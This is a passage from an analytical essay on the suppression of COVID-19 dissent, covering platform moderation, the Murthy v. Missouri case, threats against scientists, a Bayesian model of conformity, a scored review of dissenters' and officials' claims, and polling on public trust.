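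*Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues, 2022) draws on press reports to list several restrictions on the Declaration and its authors. It says that Google changed its search rankings so that fewer people would find the Declaration's website. In February 2021 Facebook deleted a page run by scientists involved with the Declaration. In April YouTube removed a recording of a public hearing at which its authors appeared with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Twitter left up a post in which Kulldorff said that not everyone needed the vaccine, but stopped people from liking or sharing it. The Google claim is the hardest to check, since a website's ranking can fall for many reasons.

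Twitter also restricted Bhattacharya without telling him. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he gave selected journalists access to internal records, which they published as the "Twitter Files". ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) explains that Twitter had announced in 2018 that it would limit the visibility of some accounts, but had secretly put Bhattacharya on a "Trends Blacklist", which kept his posts from trending. In Fox News' *Dr. Jay Bhattacharya on Twitter's COVID censorship*, he says that he was blacklisted as soon as he joined in August 2021 and that only his followers could see his posts, a broader restriction than the one ProMarket describes. Because he didn't know about the penalty, he could not appeal it. It did not keep the Declaration from the public, since the Declaration was already ten months old and famous by then.

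During 2020 Facebook demoted posts containing what it called conspiracy theories about the virus's origin, according to *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in a lawsuit over such restrictions. In early February 2021 it expanded the list of false claims it removed to include the claim that the virus was man-made or manufactured. It dropped that rule about fifteen weeks later, on 26 May, as President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to reexamine the origin.

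As worded, the rule did not cover an accident with a natural virus, though a user who saw posts disappear could easily have thought it did. Facebook also had decent evidence that the virus was not engineered, but that evidence hardly changed between February and May. The difference by May was that prominent scientists and the president had publicly said the question was open.

### *Murthy v. Missouri*

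Missouri and Louisiana sued federal officials in May 2022, accusing them of pressuring social media companies into censoring Americans. Five users joined the case that August: Bhattacharya, Kulldorff, the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriarty, the owner of a news website, and Jill Hines, who campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates. The First Amendment to the US constitution limits how the government can restrict speech, but private companies can mostly restrict what they like, so the plaintiffs had to show that officials were behind the restrictions.

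Dissenting scientists had evidence of government pressure on social media companies. In 2021 White House officials repeatedly pushed Facebook to suppress vaccine misinformation, and one wrote that they were "considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. In July 2023 a district judge ordered many officials to stop pressing the companies to remove protected speech. An appeals court upheld a narrower order.

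On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, holding that none of the plaintiffs had standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order limiting what officials could do in future, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them again. By the time Hines joined the case, the officials' contacts with the companies about COVID-19 had "slowed to a trickle".

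The Court also found most of the links between the government and past restrictions weak. Platforms first restricted each of the three doctors in 2020, before the White House and the CDC began talking to those platforms. Kulldorff complained that Twitter and LinkedIn had restricted his posts about natural immunity, but the plaintiffs' evidence concerned Facebook, which had told the White House about demoting somebody else's post. Hines came closest to showing a link, with one or two possible instances.

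The ruling did not decide whether officials had broken the law. The majority accepted that the government had played a part in at least some of the platforms' choices, but it did not say when persuasion becomes coercion. It did not examine Collins's and Fauci's conduct because the NIH and NIAID were no longer covered by the order. National Review reported that Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenting justices, thought at least one plaintiff had standing and went on to address the First Amendment question. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office quotes the dissenters as calling the officials' campaign "blatantly unconstitutional".

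The Supreme Court majority noted that Facebook had announced its wider rules on COVID-19 claims before White House officials began contacting it. Emails released in 2023 by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee complicate that account. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, asked why the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made instead of just demoting them. A colleague replied that it had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and should not have removed them. Both accounts could be partly right if Facebook was anticipating what a new administration would want, or if the "others" had more influence than the administration.

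The case ended in a settlement on 23 March 2026, after the Trump administration had stopped defending the officials' conduct. The agreement binds the surgeon general, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and covers only the plaintiffs' own speech on five platforms (DiResta, 2026, *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*). Officials may still say that a post is wrong, as long as they don't threaten punishment (Scarcella, 2026, *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties*). News reports gave the agreement's term as ten years, but the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden consent decree* describes the ban as permanent.

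In *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, the Missouri Attorney General's Office says the agreement ends "the biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history". DiResta replies that no court found any such violation and that the agreement disclaims any admission. She is involved in the wider dispute, since Hines and another plaintiff sued her in 2023 over her research on online misinformation. But she is right that a settlement between parties who by then wanted the same outcome is not evidence of what officials did in 2021.

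### What dissenting doctors told interviewers

Court records contain little about ostracism. Shir-Raz and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and scientists from seven countries, 12 of them men, for about 90 minutes each. Interviewees said newspapers had stopped taking their articles, journals had rejected or retracted their papers, and employers had dismissed them. One described losing a journal editorship and several committee posts without explanation. Another said a medical board had investigated his licence three times without reprimanding him. All 13 said they had decided to fight back.

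Shir-Raz and colleagues found the interviewees through a Google search for well-known critics of pandemic policy and through referrals from earlier interviewees. This method can show what dissenters experienced and felt, but not how common those experiences were. As the researchers acknowledge, it was also unlikely to find people who fell silent early, so it may have missed those most affected. They nevertheless write that censoring leading scientists became "a regular phenomenon", which 13 selected cases cannot show. Because the interviewees are anonymous and the employers and journals gave no account of their own, readers can't judge whether a retraction or a dismissal was justified.

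The study also counts ordinary criticism as a tactic of suppression. One interviewee complained that the *Wall Street Journal* had let a junior doctor write a "defamatory piece" about senior ones. The complaint is serious if the piece contained false statements about them, but an article by a less distinguished author is not in itself censorship. A 2022 post on the blog Respectful Insolence, *criticism and quality control ≠ censorship and defamation*, makes this objection. It also calls the interviewees "a bunch of cranks" without knowing who they were, which is a good example of the derogatory labelling they described.

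### Threats against scientists who backed official advice

People also threatened scientists who held mainstream views. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Twenty-two per cent said they had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 per cent said they had received death threats. The sample was not random, and scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to reply.

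Some of the threats were serious. The Belgian virologist Marc Van Ranst spent weeks in a safe house in 2021 after a soldier who had threatened him disappeared from his barracks with weapons. In 2022 an American court sentenced a man to about three years in prison for emailing threats to kill Fauci. Bhattacharya says he also received death threats. Anonymous abusers can silence a scientist without any influence over grants or platforms, which is why Whitty worried about naming advisers.

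### The "merchants of doubt" label

*Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, described how a few scientists helped the tobacco industry, and later opponents of climate policy, dispute well-established findings to delay regulation. In September 2021 Gavin Yamey, a global health researcher, and David Gorski, the surgeon who writes the blog Respectful Insolence, applied the label "merchants of doubt" to COVID-19 dissenters in an essay for the *BMJ*. In a new preface to another of her books, Oreskes called the scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration "anti-experts".

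There is a case for the comparison. A think tank with political reasons to oppose restrictions hosted the authors. Anyone could sign the Declaration online, and its tens of thousands of signatures could make a dispute among specialists look larger than it was. Doubt that delays action can also lead to deaths, even if the people spreading it are sincere.

But the comparison is weak. Tobacco companies had a steady interest in denying that smoking caused cancer, and the dissenting scientists had no comparable industry behind them. The three scientists who wrote the Declaration had all made similar arguments before they met at AIER, and the *BMJ* later corrected some factual claims in Yamey and Gorski's essay. The disease was also less than a year old, so there was much less settled knowledge to cast doubt on than with smoking.

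Oreskes herself says that people may reasonably be sceptical of a scientific community if there is evidence that it suppresses some voices. Readers had reason to check the Declaration more carefully because of who hosted its authors, but that link could not show that its premises were false. Critics could show that only by arguing about infections and deaths, as the *Lancet* signatories did.

### Whether platforms should restrict false health claims

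False health claims can kill people quickly. In early 2020 hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, many of them because of rumours that alcohol protected against the virus. A correction a week later would not have saved someone who had already drunk it. People who refuse a vaccine because of a false claim may also infect others who never saw the claim. Facebook had been removing some false health claims since 2018, including ones about a measles outbreak in Samoa that killed 83 people in 2019, mostly small children.

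Supporters of restriction can add that platforms have no neutral option, because their software already ranks posts and may favour the most shocking ones. A company that makes posts promoting a false cure less prominent has not stopped anyone from publishing them elsewhere.

Opponents of removal reply that whoever decides what is false will often be wrong in a new epidemic. A platform that removed every post contradicting official advice in March 2020 would have removed posts saying that the virus was airborne or that the public should wear masks. Removal also hides objections that might reveal such mistakes. If a removed claim turns out to be plausible, people have a reason to distrust later removals, including justified ones.

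The reasoning about inductive risk from the case of school closures helps here too. A platform should ask how likely a claim is to be true, how much harm it does if it is false, and how much the public loses if the platform removes a true one. Methanol is certainly not a cure and the harm is immediate, so removal is easy to justify. The claim that the virus was man-made was probably false, but somebody who read it faced no physical danger, while removing it got in the way of a legitimate inquiry. (It could expose Chinese scientists to threats, which platforms could remove directly.)

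The Great Barrington Declaration was mainly a policy recommendation. A platform can check a claim about how many old people die of COVID-19, but it can't determine whether the benefits of lockdowns justify the harms, because that is partly a value judgment. Platforms therefore had a much weaker case for restricting such arguments than for restricting posts that promoted false cures, even if the recommended policy would have been disastrous. They could still add links to critics' responses.

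### Why silence weakens a consensus

People who can't judge the evidence themselves often ask how many experts agree, but agreement is good evidence only if experts who disagreed would have said so.

Suppose an expert who speaks freely endorses a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. An endorsement is then 1.8 times as likely if the claim is true. If ten such experts judge independently and all endorse the claim, their endorsements multiply the odds that it is true by 1.8^10, or about 357.

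Now suppose that 80 per cent of the experts who would have dissented publicly endorse the claim because they fear for their grants or reputations. The probability of an endorsement becomes 0.98 (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) if the claim is true and 0.9 (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) if it is false.

| | Experts speak freely | 80% of would-be dissenters conform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of endorsing a true claim | 0.9 | 0.98 |
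| Chance of endorsing a false claim | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Each endorsement multiplies the odds by | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| Ten endorsements multiply the odds by | 357 | 2.3 |
| Probability of truth, starting from 50% | 99.7% | 70% |

The public sees the same ten endorsements with or without conformity. With conformity, it would take about 69 endorsements to provide as much evidence as ten would without it. The claim may still be true, but the agreement is no longer a strong reason to believe it.

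In this model, an open dissent is equally strong evidence against a claim even when most would-be dissenters conform. If one in five speaks out, the chance of hearing a given expert dissent is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so dissent is still five times as likely if the claim is false. The number of endorsements needed to cancel one dissent rises from about three when experts speak freely to about nineteen when most dissenters conform.

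That result assumes that dissenters who speak out judge evidence as well as those who stay silent. Some may enjoy the attention or have already made up their minds, which would make their dissent weaker evidence. The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many experts conformed during the pandemic. Experts who have read the same few studies or signed the same letter are also not independent, so the 80 signatures in *The Lancet* and the thousands on the Declaration were weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgments. Threats can have the opposite effect, making support for official advice look smaller than it is.

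Public agreement can also overstate private confidence, as it did with the 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper on the virus's origin. At least one of its five authors, Andersen, was less sure than he sounded.

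## Which dissenters turned out to be right

Open dissent is strong evidence against a claim only if the dissenters judge evidence about as well as the people who agree with the claim. With several years of data, researchers can now check many of the claims dissenters made during the pandemic.

### The scoring rule

The fairest way to judge who was right is to score specific, dated claims rather than people. For each claim, the questions are whether evidence has since settled it, which evidence did so, and whether the person gave the right reason. The reason matters because people can be right by luck. Someone who refused a vaccine because he thought it contained a microchip gets no credit when vaccinated people later catch the virus.

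Data can show whether the forecasts behind a recommendation such as "open the schools" were accurate, but data alone cannot show whether the recommendation was right. The same standard applies to official claims.

| Claim and date | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Was the reason sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks will probably slow the spread at little cost (April 2020) | Partly right | Trials suggest a modest benefit from surgical masks | Yes |
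| The virus spreads through shared air (July 2020) | Right | Infections between people who had no close contact | Yes |
| The virus came from a laboratory accident (2020) | Unresolved | None yet | Unknown |
| Long school closures will set pupils back, poor pupils most (2020) | Right | Test results | Yes |
| Infection kills fewer than 0.2 per cent (April 2020) | Wrong for the United States | Later antibody surveys and death counts | Partly |
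| Hydroxychloroquine treats COVID-19 (March 2020) | Wrong | A large hospital trial | No |
| Ivermectin prevents and treats it (December 2020) | Wrong on treatment, unsupported on prevention | Trials in outpatients | No |
| Society can shield the vulnerable while the virus spreads (October 2020) | Not borne out, but never fully tried | Deaths in care homes | Partly |
| Deaths a year from now will be similar whatever countries do (May 2020) | Wrong on that date | Nordic death counts | Partly |
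| Delaying second doses will save lives (December 2020) | Right for that winter | English infection and hospital data | Yes |
| The new vaccines sometimes inflame young men's hearts (early 2021) | Right | Israeli and American monitoring | Yes |
| The vaccines have killed 150,000 Americans (2021) | Wrong | Death records | No |
| *Official:* COVID-19 is not airborne (WHO, March 2020) | Wrong | Same as for shared air | No |
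| *Official:* about 1 per cent of infected people will die (British planners, early 2020) | Roughly right, probably too low | Later antibody surveys | Yes |
| *Official:* vaccinated people do not carry the virus (CDC director, March 2021) | Wrong as stated | Infections among vaccinated people | Partly |

Critics of school closures were right about the lost learning, but nobody has measured well how much protection the closures gave, so they may still have been worth it. People who said in 2020 that a laboratory accident was possible were right that the evidence allowed for one, but the origin of the virus is still unknown.

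### Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin

In March 2020 Didier Raoult, a prominent French microbiologist, reported that hydroxychloroquine had cleared the virus from most of his patients within six days. His team had treated 26 patients but analysed only 20. Of the six they left out, three had gone into intensive care and one had died. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

Some officials supported hydroxychloroquine. President Trump promoted it, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its emergency use in hospitals on 28 March 2020, then withdrew the authorisation in June.

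RECOVERY, a British trial, showed that hydroxychloroquine did not meaningfully reduce deaths among hospital patients. It randomly assigned 1,561 people to the drug and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0 per cent of those assigned hydroxychloroquine and 25.0 per cent of those assigned usual care had died. The confidence interval for the ratio of death rates ran from 0.97 to 1.23, which was consistent with a reduction in deaths of at most 3 per cent. The same trial found that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced the death rate among ventilated patients from 41.4 to 29.3 per cent, so its methods could detect a treatment that worked.

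Supporters replied that doctors had to give hydroxychloroquine early. In an American trial of 821 people who had just been exposed to the virus, 11.8 per cent of those taking the drug fell ill, compared with 14.3 per cent on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later trial in more than 4,600 people, mostly health workers, found about 15 per cent fewer symptomatic infections among those who took it before exposure, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The drug may therefore have a small preventive effect, but this is much less than Raoult claimed.

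Large trials did not show a clear benefit from ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. In December 2020 Pierre Kory, an American intensive care doctor, had told a Senate committee that people who took it would not get sick. One of the most favourable studies, from Egypt, was withdrawn in July 2021 after a student found duplicated patient records. In the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, 14.7 per cent of 679 patients on ivermectin needed hospital care or a long emergency visit, compared with 16.3 per cent of 679 on placebo. The uncertainty interval for the drug's effect ran from a 30 per cent reduction in risk to a 16 per cent increase. An American trial then tested a higher dose for six days, and the median recovery time was 11 days with or without the drug.

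Some of the positive ivermectin trials may have been honest. Positive results came disproportionately from places where intestinal worms are common, and the steroids used to treat COVID-19 can make one such infection fatal. Patients there could benefit from ivermectin because it killed the worms.

### How deadly the virus was

In March 2020, Bendavid and Bhattacharya argued in *Is the Coronavirus as Deadly as They Say?* that projected deaths might be "orders of magnitude too high". The WHO's estimated fatality rate of 2 to 4 per cent left out untested infections, and they wrote that including these could mean 20,000 deaths rather than 2 million.

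They were right about the bias, and they tried to measure it. On 3 and 4 April their team tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and about 50 tested positive. They concluded that there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, which implied a fatality rate below 0.2 per cent. Palo Alto Online's *Antibody studies spur debate, skepticism* (2020) reported that other scientists objected at once.

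The main problem was false positives. The study found 50 positives among 3,330 people. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of uninfected people, as the team estimated, about 17 of those positives were false and 33 were real. If it wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent, all 50 could have been false. The team had first estimated the error rate from about 400 samples, too few to rule out 1.5 per cent. In *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, a review of the study, Johns Hopkins reviewers said the data did not support its conclusion, because a modest change in this error rate changed the result substantially.

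The team revised its paper with more test data. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the new estimates as 1.2 per cent of the county infected after correcting for test errors, and 2.8 per cent after also weighting the volunteers to match the county's population. Two reanalyses by others gave ranges of 0.27 to 3.21 per cent and 0 to 2.1 per cent. The 2.8 per cent figure implied about 53,000 infections and a fatality rate of 0.17 per cent. At 1.2 per cent, the same number of deaths gives a fatality rate of about 0.4 per cent. The team had recruited the volunteers through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people who suspected they had been ill.

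Within three weeks, the 0.17 per cent fatality rate could be checked against deaths in New York City. By early May 2020, about 19,000 of the city's 8.4 million people, or 0.23 per cent, had died of confirmed or probable COVID-19. Even if every New Yorker had caught the virus, the fatality rate there would have been above 0.17 per cent.

*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a *Lancet* study based on more than 2,000 antibody surveys, puts the American infection fatality rate at 1.28 per cent in April 2020, falling to 0.75 per cent by January 2021. *COVID-19, infection fatality rate (IFR) implied by the serology, antibody, testing* (Wilson, 2025) uses New York data to estimate a national rate of 0.86 per cent. By these estimates, the confirmed-case rate was too high by a factor of about two to five, and the Santa Clara estimate was too low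 by a factor of about four to eight. The British worst case used a rate of 1 per cent, lower than the *Lancet* study's estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the UK in April 2020.

John Ioannidis, a co-author of the Santa Clara study, is harder to judge because he made several claims. In Ioannidis (2020), *A fiasco in the making*, he warned in March that governments were acting without reliable data. Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* quotes the passage critics remember him for, in which he calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 per cent of the population caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those infected died. The United States passed that number on 6 April. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* points out that he also allowed for deaths approaching the scale of the 1918 flu pandemic, but he earns little credit for this because a range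 so wide would have contained almost any outcome.

In October 2020 Ioannidis's *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* reported a median rate of 0.23 per cent across 51 locations, after correcting for missed antibodies. He was closer this time, as the *Lancet* study found a median across countries of 0.47 per cent in April 2020 and 0.31 per cent the following January. A median counts each location once, including many with young populations, so it is a poor guide to the rate in a country with a population as old as Italy's. His own median for places with more than 500 deaths per million people was 0.57 per cent.

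### The plan in the Great Barrington Declaration

The *Great Barrington Declaration* (2023), as published by the UK inquiry, makes several testable claims, including that the risk of death was "more than a thousand-fold higher in the old and infirm than the young". In the *Lancet* study, an infected 80-year-old was about 3,500 times as likely to die as a 7-year-old, about 580 times as likely as a 20-year-old and 140 times as likely as a 30-year-old. The claim was right for children but exaggerated for most working adults.

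The age gap in death rates was the best argument for the plan to shield older people, but it also meant that shielding had to be almost complete. If a million 30-year-olds all caught the virus, about 570 would die. About 7,200 infections among a million 80-year-olds would cause as many deaths, so the toll would double if shielding failed for about 0.7% of them.

To protect old people, the Declaration proposed staffing nursing homes with people who had recovered from COVID-19, testing other staff and visitors often, and delivering groceries to pensioners at home. It said that public health professionals could work out further measures, including for multigenerational households.

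Care homes provide the best evidence on whether such shielding could work while the virus spread freely. *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of COVID-19 deaths per 100 nursing home beds up to October 2021. Sweden, which had the most infection in the community, had 7.0, compared with 2.4 in Denmark and 0.7 each in Norway and Finland. Sweden's official inquiry, the Coronavirus Commission (2022), concluded that the belief in protecting old people had proved "more of a hope than a plan".

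Supporters can fairly answer that Sweden's policy in spring 2020 predated the Declaration by months and did not include its measures. Countries with strict lockdowns also failed to protect their care homes. Trust for America's Health's *20 Public Health Organizations Condemn Herd Immunity Scheme* (2020) called the Declaration a political statement, which did not rebut its claim that the measures were practical.

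The timing of the vaccine hurt the plan more. The Declaration warned that keeping restrictions until a vaccine arrived would cause "irreparable damage", but the first dose outside a trial came nine weeks later. An old person who avoided infection that winter had a good chance of first being exposed to the virus after vaccination, when it was far less likely to kill them.

The Declaration was vague about herd immunity. It defined the term as the point where the rate of new infections is stable and said every population would reach it, but gave no date. The figure of about three months that circulated came from accounts of the plan. Other dissenters were more specific. Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, wrote in February 2021 that the United States would have herd immunity by April. The Delta variant caused a large wave that summer, and Omicron a larger one that winter. Immunity against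 infection faded within months, so people who had recovered could not shield the vulnerable for long. Protection against severe illness lasted longer.

### Sweden

Sweden relied mainly on voluntary advice and kept schools open for children under 16. Johan Giesecke, its former state epidemiologist, predicted in *The Lancet* on 5 May 2020 that deaths a year later would be similar across countries whatever measures they took. By May 2021, Sweden had roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway.

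Excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends predict, avoids differences in how countries test for COVID-19 and record causes of death. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for age and sex and used the trend from 2010 to 2019 to predict expected deaths. The last row gives reported COVID-19 deaths from Burström and colleagues.

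| Per 100,000 people | Denmark | Finland | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths, 2020 | 1 | 15 | 6 | 75 |
| Excess deaths, 2021 | 33 | 45 | 27 | 17 |
| Excess deaths, 2022 | 52 | 130 | 88 | 25 |
| Excess deaths, 2020–2022 | 86 | 190 | 121 | 117 |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths to end of 2023 | 162 | 206 | 106 | 257 |

Sweden's excess deaths over three years look similar to Norway's, but Sweden has by far the most reported COVID-19 deaths. The intervals for the three-year excess totals are too wide to rank the two countries with confidence, running from −6 to 240 for Sweden and from 0 to 242 for Norway.

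The ranking also depends on the baseline. When Burström and colleagues used average deaths in 2015–2019, Sweden had the lowest excess deaths of the four countries, at 4.4 per cent, and Denmark had 6.6 per cent. When they used population forecasts made before the pandemic, which allow for an ageing population, Sweden had 4.2 per cent and Denmark 4.3 per cent. Denmark does best in the age-adjusted figures above. *Public health authorities in Germany during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* cites an estimate that by mid-2023 Sweden had 3.5 per cent fewer deaths than expected, among the best results anywhere.

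In March 2023 a Swedish newspaper reported that Sweden had the lowest excess mortality in the European Union from 2020 to 2022, and admirers of its policy took this as vindication. Lindström (2024), in *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, objected that the total does not show when people died. In Sweden 60 per cent of the excess came in 2020, whereas Norway had none that year and 80 per cent of its excess in 2022. He calculated that if Sweden's deaths had followed Norway's timing, about 7,000 people would have died two years later than they did, gaining a total of about 14,000 years of life.

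Critics at the time therefore had a good case about 2020. *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (Brusselaers, Steadson and colleagues, 2022) accuses the country's health agency of ignoring scientific evidence and quietly pursuing herd immunity. Officials denied that herd immunity was the aim, though they called it a welcome side effect. But critics who expected Sweden to fare far worse than its neighbours in the longer run were wrong, at least on excess mortality.

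Neither side can use the comparison as a clean test of lockdowns. Burström and colleagues cite an index of government restrictions that gives Sweden, Norway and Finland similar averages from March to June 2020, though Sweden was looser in the first weeks. That suggests timing mattered more than overall strictness. The commission called the voluntary approach "fundamentally correct" and supported keeping schools open, but it thought Sweden should have closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor venues for a time in mid-March 2020. It was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary, partly because many countries that used them had done worse.

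### Vaccine doses, side effects and transmission

Pfizer's schedule put the second vaccine dose three weeks after the first. While vaccines were scarce, advocates of "first doses first", including the economist Alex Tabarrok, wanted to delay the second dose so that more people could get a first one soon. If two doses protect 95 per cent of people, giving 50 people two doses each protects about 48 of them. Giving the same 100 doses to 100 people protects more if one dose works in over 48 per cent. Two Canadian researchers used Pfizer's trial data to recalculate the efficacy of one dose, starting two weeks after it was given, and got 92.6 per cent.

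Britain adopted a gap of up to 12 weeks between vaccine doses on 30 December 2020. The FDA called such changes premature because there was little trial data on a single dose beyond three weeks, so Americans who favoured the British schedule were dissenting from their own regulator. Later studies found that the longer gap produced stronger antibody responses, and modellers estimated that it prevented about 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021.

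The answer changed with the Delta variant. One dose was only about 31 per cent effective against symptomatic illness, compared with 88 per cent for two Pfizer doses, so giving one dose each to twice as many people no longer prevented more illness. One dose still gave good protection against hospital admission. In May 2021, Britain shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks for older people.

Early reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among vaccinated young men turned out to be right. Doctors in Israel noticed cases in early 2021. On 27 April the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the agency had looked for a signal and not seen one, but by late June its advisers accepted a likely link. American reports later showed about 106 cases for every million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine given to boys of 16 and 17. Most patients recovered quickly.

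Other critics claimed that the vaccines had caused mass deaths. Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur, and two colleagues estimated in 2021 that the vaccines had killed more than 150,000 Americans. They took the number of deaths reported to a public database, which accepts reports without establishing the cause, and multiplied it to allow for under-reporting. Forthun and colleagues used Nordic death records, which do not depend on such reports, and found few weeks of excess deaths in the first half of 2021, when the Nordic countries were vaccinating their oldest people. Deaths rose later in Denmark, Finland and Norway, but Sweden had similar vaccine uptake and little excess in 2022. A French study of about 28 million adults under 60 found no rise in deaths among the vaccinated over four years.

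Officials overclaimed in the other direction. On 29 March 2021 Walensky said that CDC data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The data came from about 4,000 health and other frontline workers, among whom full vaccination had cut infections by 90 per cent. The CDC backed away from her wording within days. In July President Biden told a television audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, although Delta was already infecting some of them. Vaccination did reduce transmission in 2021, but it did so less with Delta, and the effect faded. The FDA had been more careful in December 2020, when it authorised the Pfizer vaccine and said there was no evidence yet that the vaccine prevented transmission.

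Some official forecasts cannot be tested. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* objects that modellers usually projected what would happen without restrictions, so once governments imposed restrictions, nobody could compare the projections with reality. This is a fair complaint about spring 2020, but other forecasts could be tested. In July 2021, as England lifted its rules, Neil Ferguson said that 100,000 daily cases were almost inevitable. Reported cases were already peaking at roughly half that, and he acknowledged he had been wrong.

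### What was visible at the time

Dissenters' credentials were a poor guide to whether they were right. Raoult and Ioannidis had distinguished records, as did Bhattacharya, Gupta and Kulldorff, who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, while Tabarrok was an economist. Narrower expertise was a better guide. The scientists who pressed the WHO to recognize airborne spread included people who had studied exhaled particles for decades, and the answer depended on how such particles move.

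A plausible mechanism was not enough to show that a treatment would work either, since hydroxychloroquine had one and failed. It was more useful to check whether a normal dose could deliver enough of the drug. Ivermectin blocked the virus in laboratory cells, but at concentrations dozens of times higher than a normal dose produces in the blood. Pharmacologists pointed this out in 2020, before Kory testified.

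Numerical claims were the best guide to which dissenters were right, because outsiders could check them. In May 2020 Sunetra Gupta told UnHerd that the fatality rate was probably closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 1,000. Britain had by then reported about 36,000 deaths in a population of 67 million, or 1 in every 1,900 people. At a fatality rate of 1 in 10,000, that many deaths would have required more than five times as many infections as there were people in the country.

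Willingness to revise is a good sign, but revisions usually come too late to help someone deciding whom to believe, and they can be partial. The Santa Clara team improved its data on test errors and reported wider uncertainty, but its central fatality estimate stayed below 0.2 per cent.

### Why remembered dissent looks better than it was

People mostly remember the dissenters who were right, such as the early warners of 2020 and the aerosol scientists. Officials dismissed the aerosol scientists, and people who defend a new dissenter often cite them. Suppose dissenters make 1,000 claims and 50 are true. If people later remember 40 of the true claims, because they make good stories, and 20 of the 950 false ones, then two thirds of the claims they remember are true, compared with one in 20 of all the claims made.

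Defenders of official advice can make the same mistake in reverse by remembering ivermectin, where dissenters were wrong, and forgetting aerosols, where they were right. The scoring table cannot show how often dissenters were right, because it covers only famous claims and nobody has a full list of the others. To judge how much weight to give the next dissenter, a reader would need a sample of claims chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

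Later success in public life doesn't show that a dissenter was right. Jay Bhattacharya's supporters often treat his 2025 appointment as director of the NIH as vindication. An appointment could be evidence about a claim if the people making it had checked the claim first. But the Senate confirmed him by 53 votes to 47, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, so the vote mostly shows which party controlled the Senate. His appointment doesn't change the fact that his 2020 prediction about the fatality rate was wrong and his warnings about lost schooling were right.

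## How far public trust fell and what the evidence says about why

Throughout the pandemic, pollsters asked people how much they trusted experts and officials. In the United States, trust in scientists, doctors, health agencies and politicians changed in different ways, as did trust among Republicans and Democrats.

### What the polls asked

Since 2016, Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". Roy Perlis and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2024) used 24 rounds of an internet survey to track trust in "physicians and hospitals". Two other series track trust in the CDC. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports how many people trust the agency's health recommendations. KFF (2026), a health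 research organisation, asks whether people trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. In March 2020, when KFF asked about the coronavirus instead, about 85 per cent trusted the agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026).

| Question to US adults | First reading | Later readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists: at least "a fair amount" of confidence (Pew) | 87% (April 2020) | 77% (December 2021), 77% (October 2025) |
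| Elected officials: same question (Pew) | 36% (April 2020) | 24% (December 2021), 28% (October 2025) |
| Physicians and hospitals: trust "a lot" (Perlis and colleagues) | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) |
| CDC: trust its health recommendations (Harvard and de Beaumont) | 74% (February 2022) | 77% (March 2025), 50% (March–April 2026) |
| CDC: at least "a fair amount" of trust (KFF) | About 85% (March 2020, on the coronavirus) | 47% (January 2026, on vaccines) |

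The fall in trust in scientists looks smaller when measured from 2016. That spring, 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 77 per cent in October 2025. Confidence had risen to 86 per cent by January 2019 and peaked in the first weeks of the pandemic. It also looks fairly steady in the General Social Survey, which has run since the 1970s. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80 per cent for 50 years, though the share with "a great deal" fell sharply in 2022.

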